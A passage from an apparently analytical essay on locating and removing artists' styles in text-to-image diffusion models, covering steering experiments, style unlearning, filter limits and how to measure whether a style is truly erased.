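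Prakash and colleagues steered SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, to add spectacles rather than an artist's style. They trained a small intervention on about 1,000 prompts, with and without spectacles. For the cartoon lion Simba, it worked in the blocks leading down to the coarse grids, but for Jack Sparrow it worked best in the blocks leading back up. The CLIP score for the Jack Sparrow picture fell from 0.32 to 0.25, so adding spectacles may have made it look less like him. If the best place to add spectacles depends on the prompt, the same may well be true of a painter's style.

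The toolkit doesn't yet support models like FLUX. Its standard scores measure how well a picture matches the prompt or how much the picture has changed, so a study of artists would need to add a measure of style. Prakash and colleagues warn that the features it locates may not capture the full causal structure of a model's behaviour.

All of these methods need access to the model's activations, and often to its weights. Users of a closed model can only send prompts and receive pictures, so only the company, or outsiders it gives access to, can remove or insert a mechanism and test what happens inside. Users can still run the four prompt conditions and check predictions about weak names and unrequested motifs. If the service doesn't let them fix the seed, they will need more pictures to get the same precision. The service may also rewrite prompts before the model receives them, so some of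 the effect could come from the rewriting.

### When control is enough

Someone who wants to protect an artist may not need such an explanation. Basu and colleagues (2024) give the example of an artist who asks a model's owner to delete their style. If an edit reliably stops the imitation without changing other pictures, the artist may not care whether the style depended on a few layers or on many shared features.

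There is good evidence that useful control doesn't require a full explanation. Zarei and colleagues made PixArt-α unlearn the styles of 30 artists, one at a time, by retraining only five of its 28 blocks. They had to know which blocks to change, but not what those blocks compute. Retraining just those five worked about as well as retraining the whole model, used roughly 30 per cent less memory and did less damage to related concepts.

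*Empty SPACE* reports that making the cross-attention layers sparse (setting many of their weights to zero) is particularly effective for erasing artistic styles, but often unnecessary for erasing objects and celebrities. Its explanation, that styles affect the whole picture and combine many qualities, is only a hypothesis. The method can be useful even if that hypothesis is wrong.

The case for control is strongest when a company runs the model on its own servers and wants to make imitation rare. The company can test the edit on the kinds of prompts its customers write, measure the side effects and fix failures as they appear. Users can't retrain the model or undo the edit.

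Once the weights are public, people can do both. Even without them, users can leave out the artist's name. Zhang and colleagues note that descriptions of brushstrokes and textures can produce a similar style, and that name-based filters can miss reworded prompts. Developers who don't know the mechanism can test only the prompts they think of. If they knew which features produced the style, they could search for other prompts that activate those features.

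Reliable control also requires a good measure of style. CSD often fails to distinguish Levitan's style from Shishkin's, so a low score after an edit wouldn't be good evidence that Levitan's style was gone. An edit that works in one model may also fail in another, as the LocoGen edit did in DeepFloyd. Without an explanation, developers then have to start again by trial and error.

The evidence needed also depends on what the company promises the artist. Tests with the artist's name can support a promise that typing the name no longer produces the style. To support a promise to delete the style, the company would at least have to show that descriptions, titles of famous works and brief retraining on unrelated art don't bring it back.
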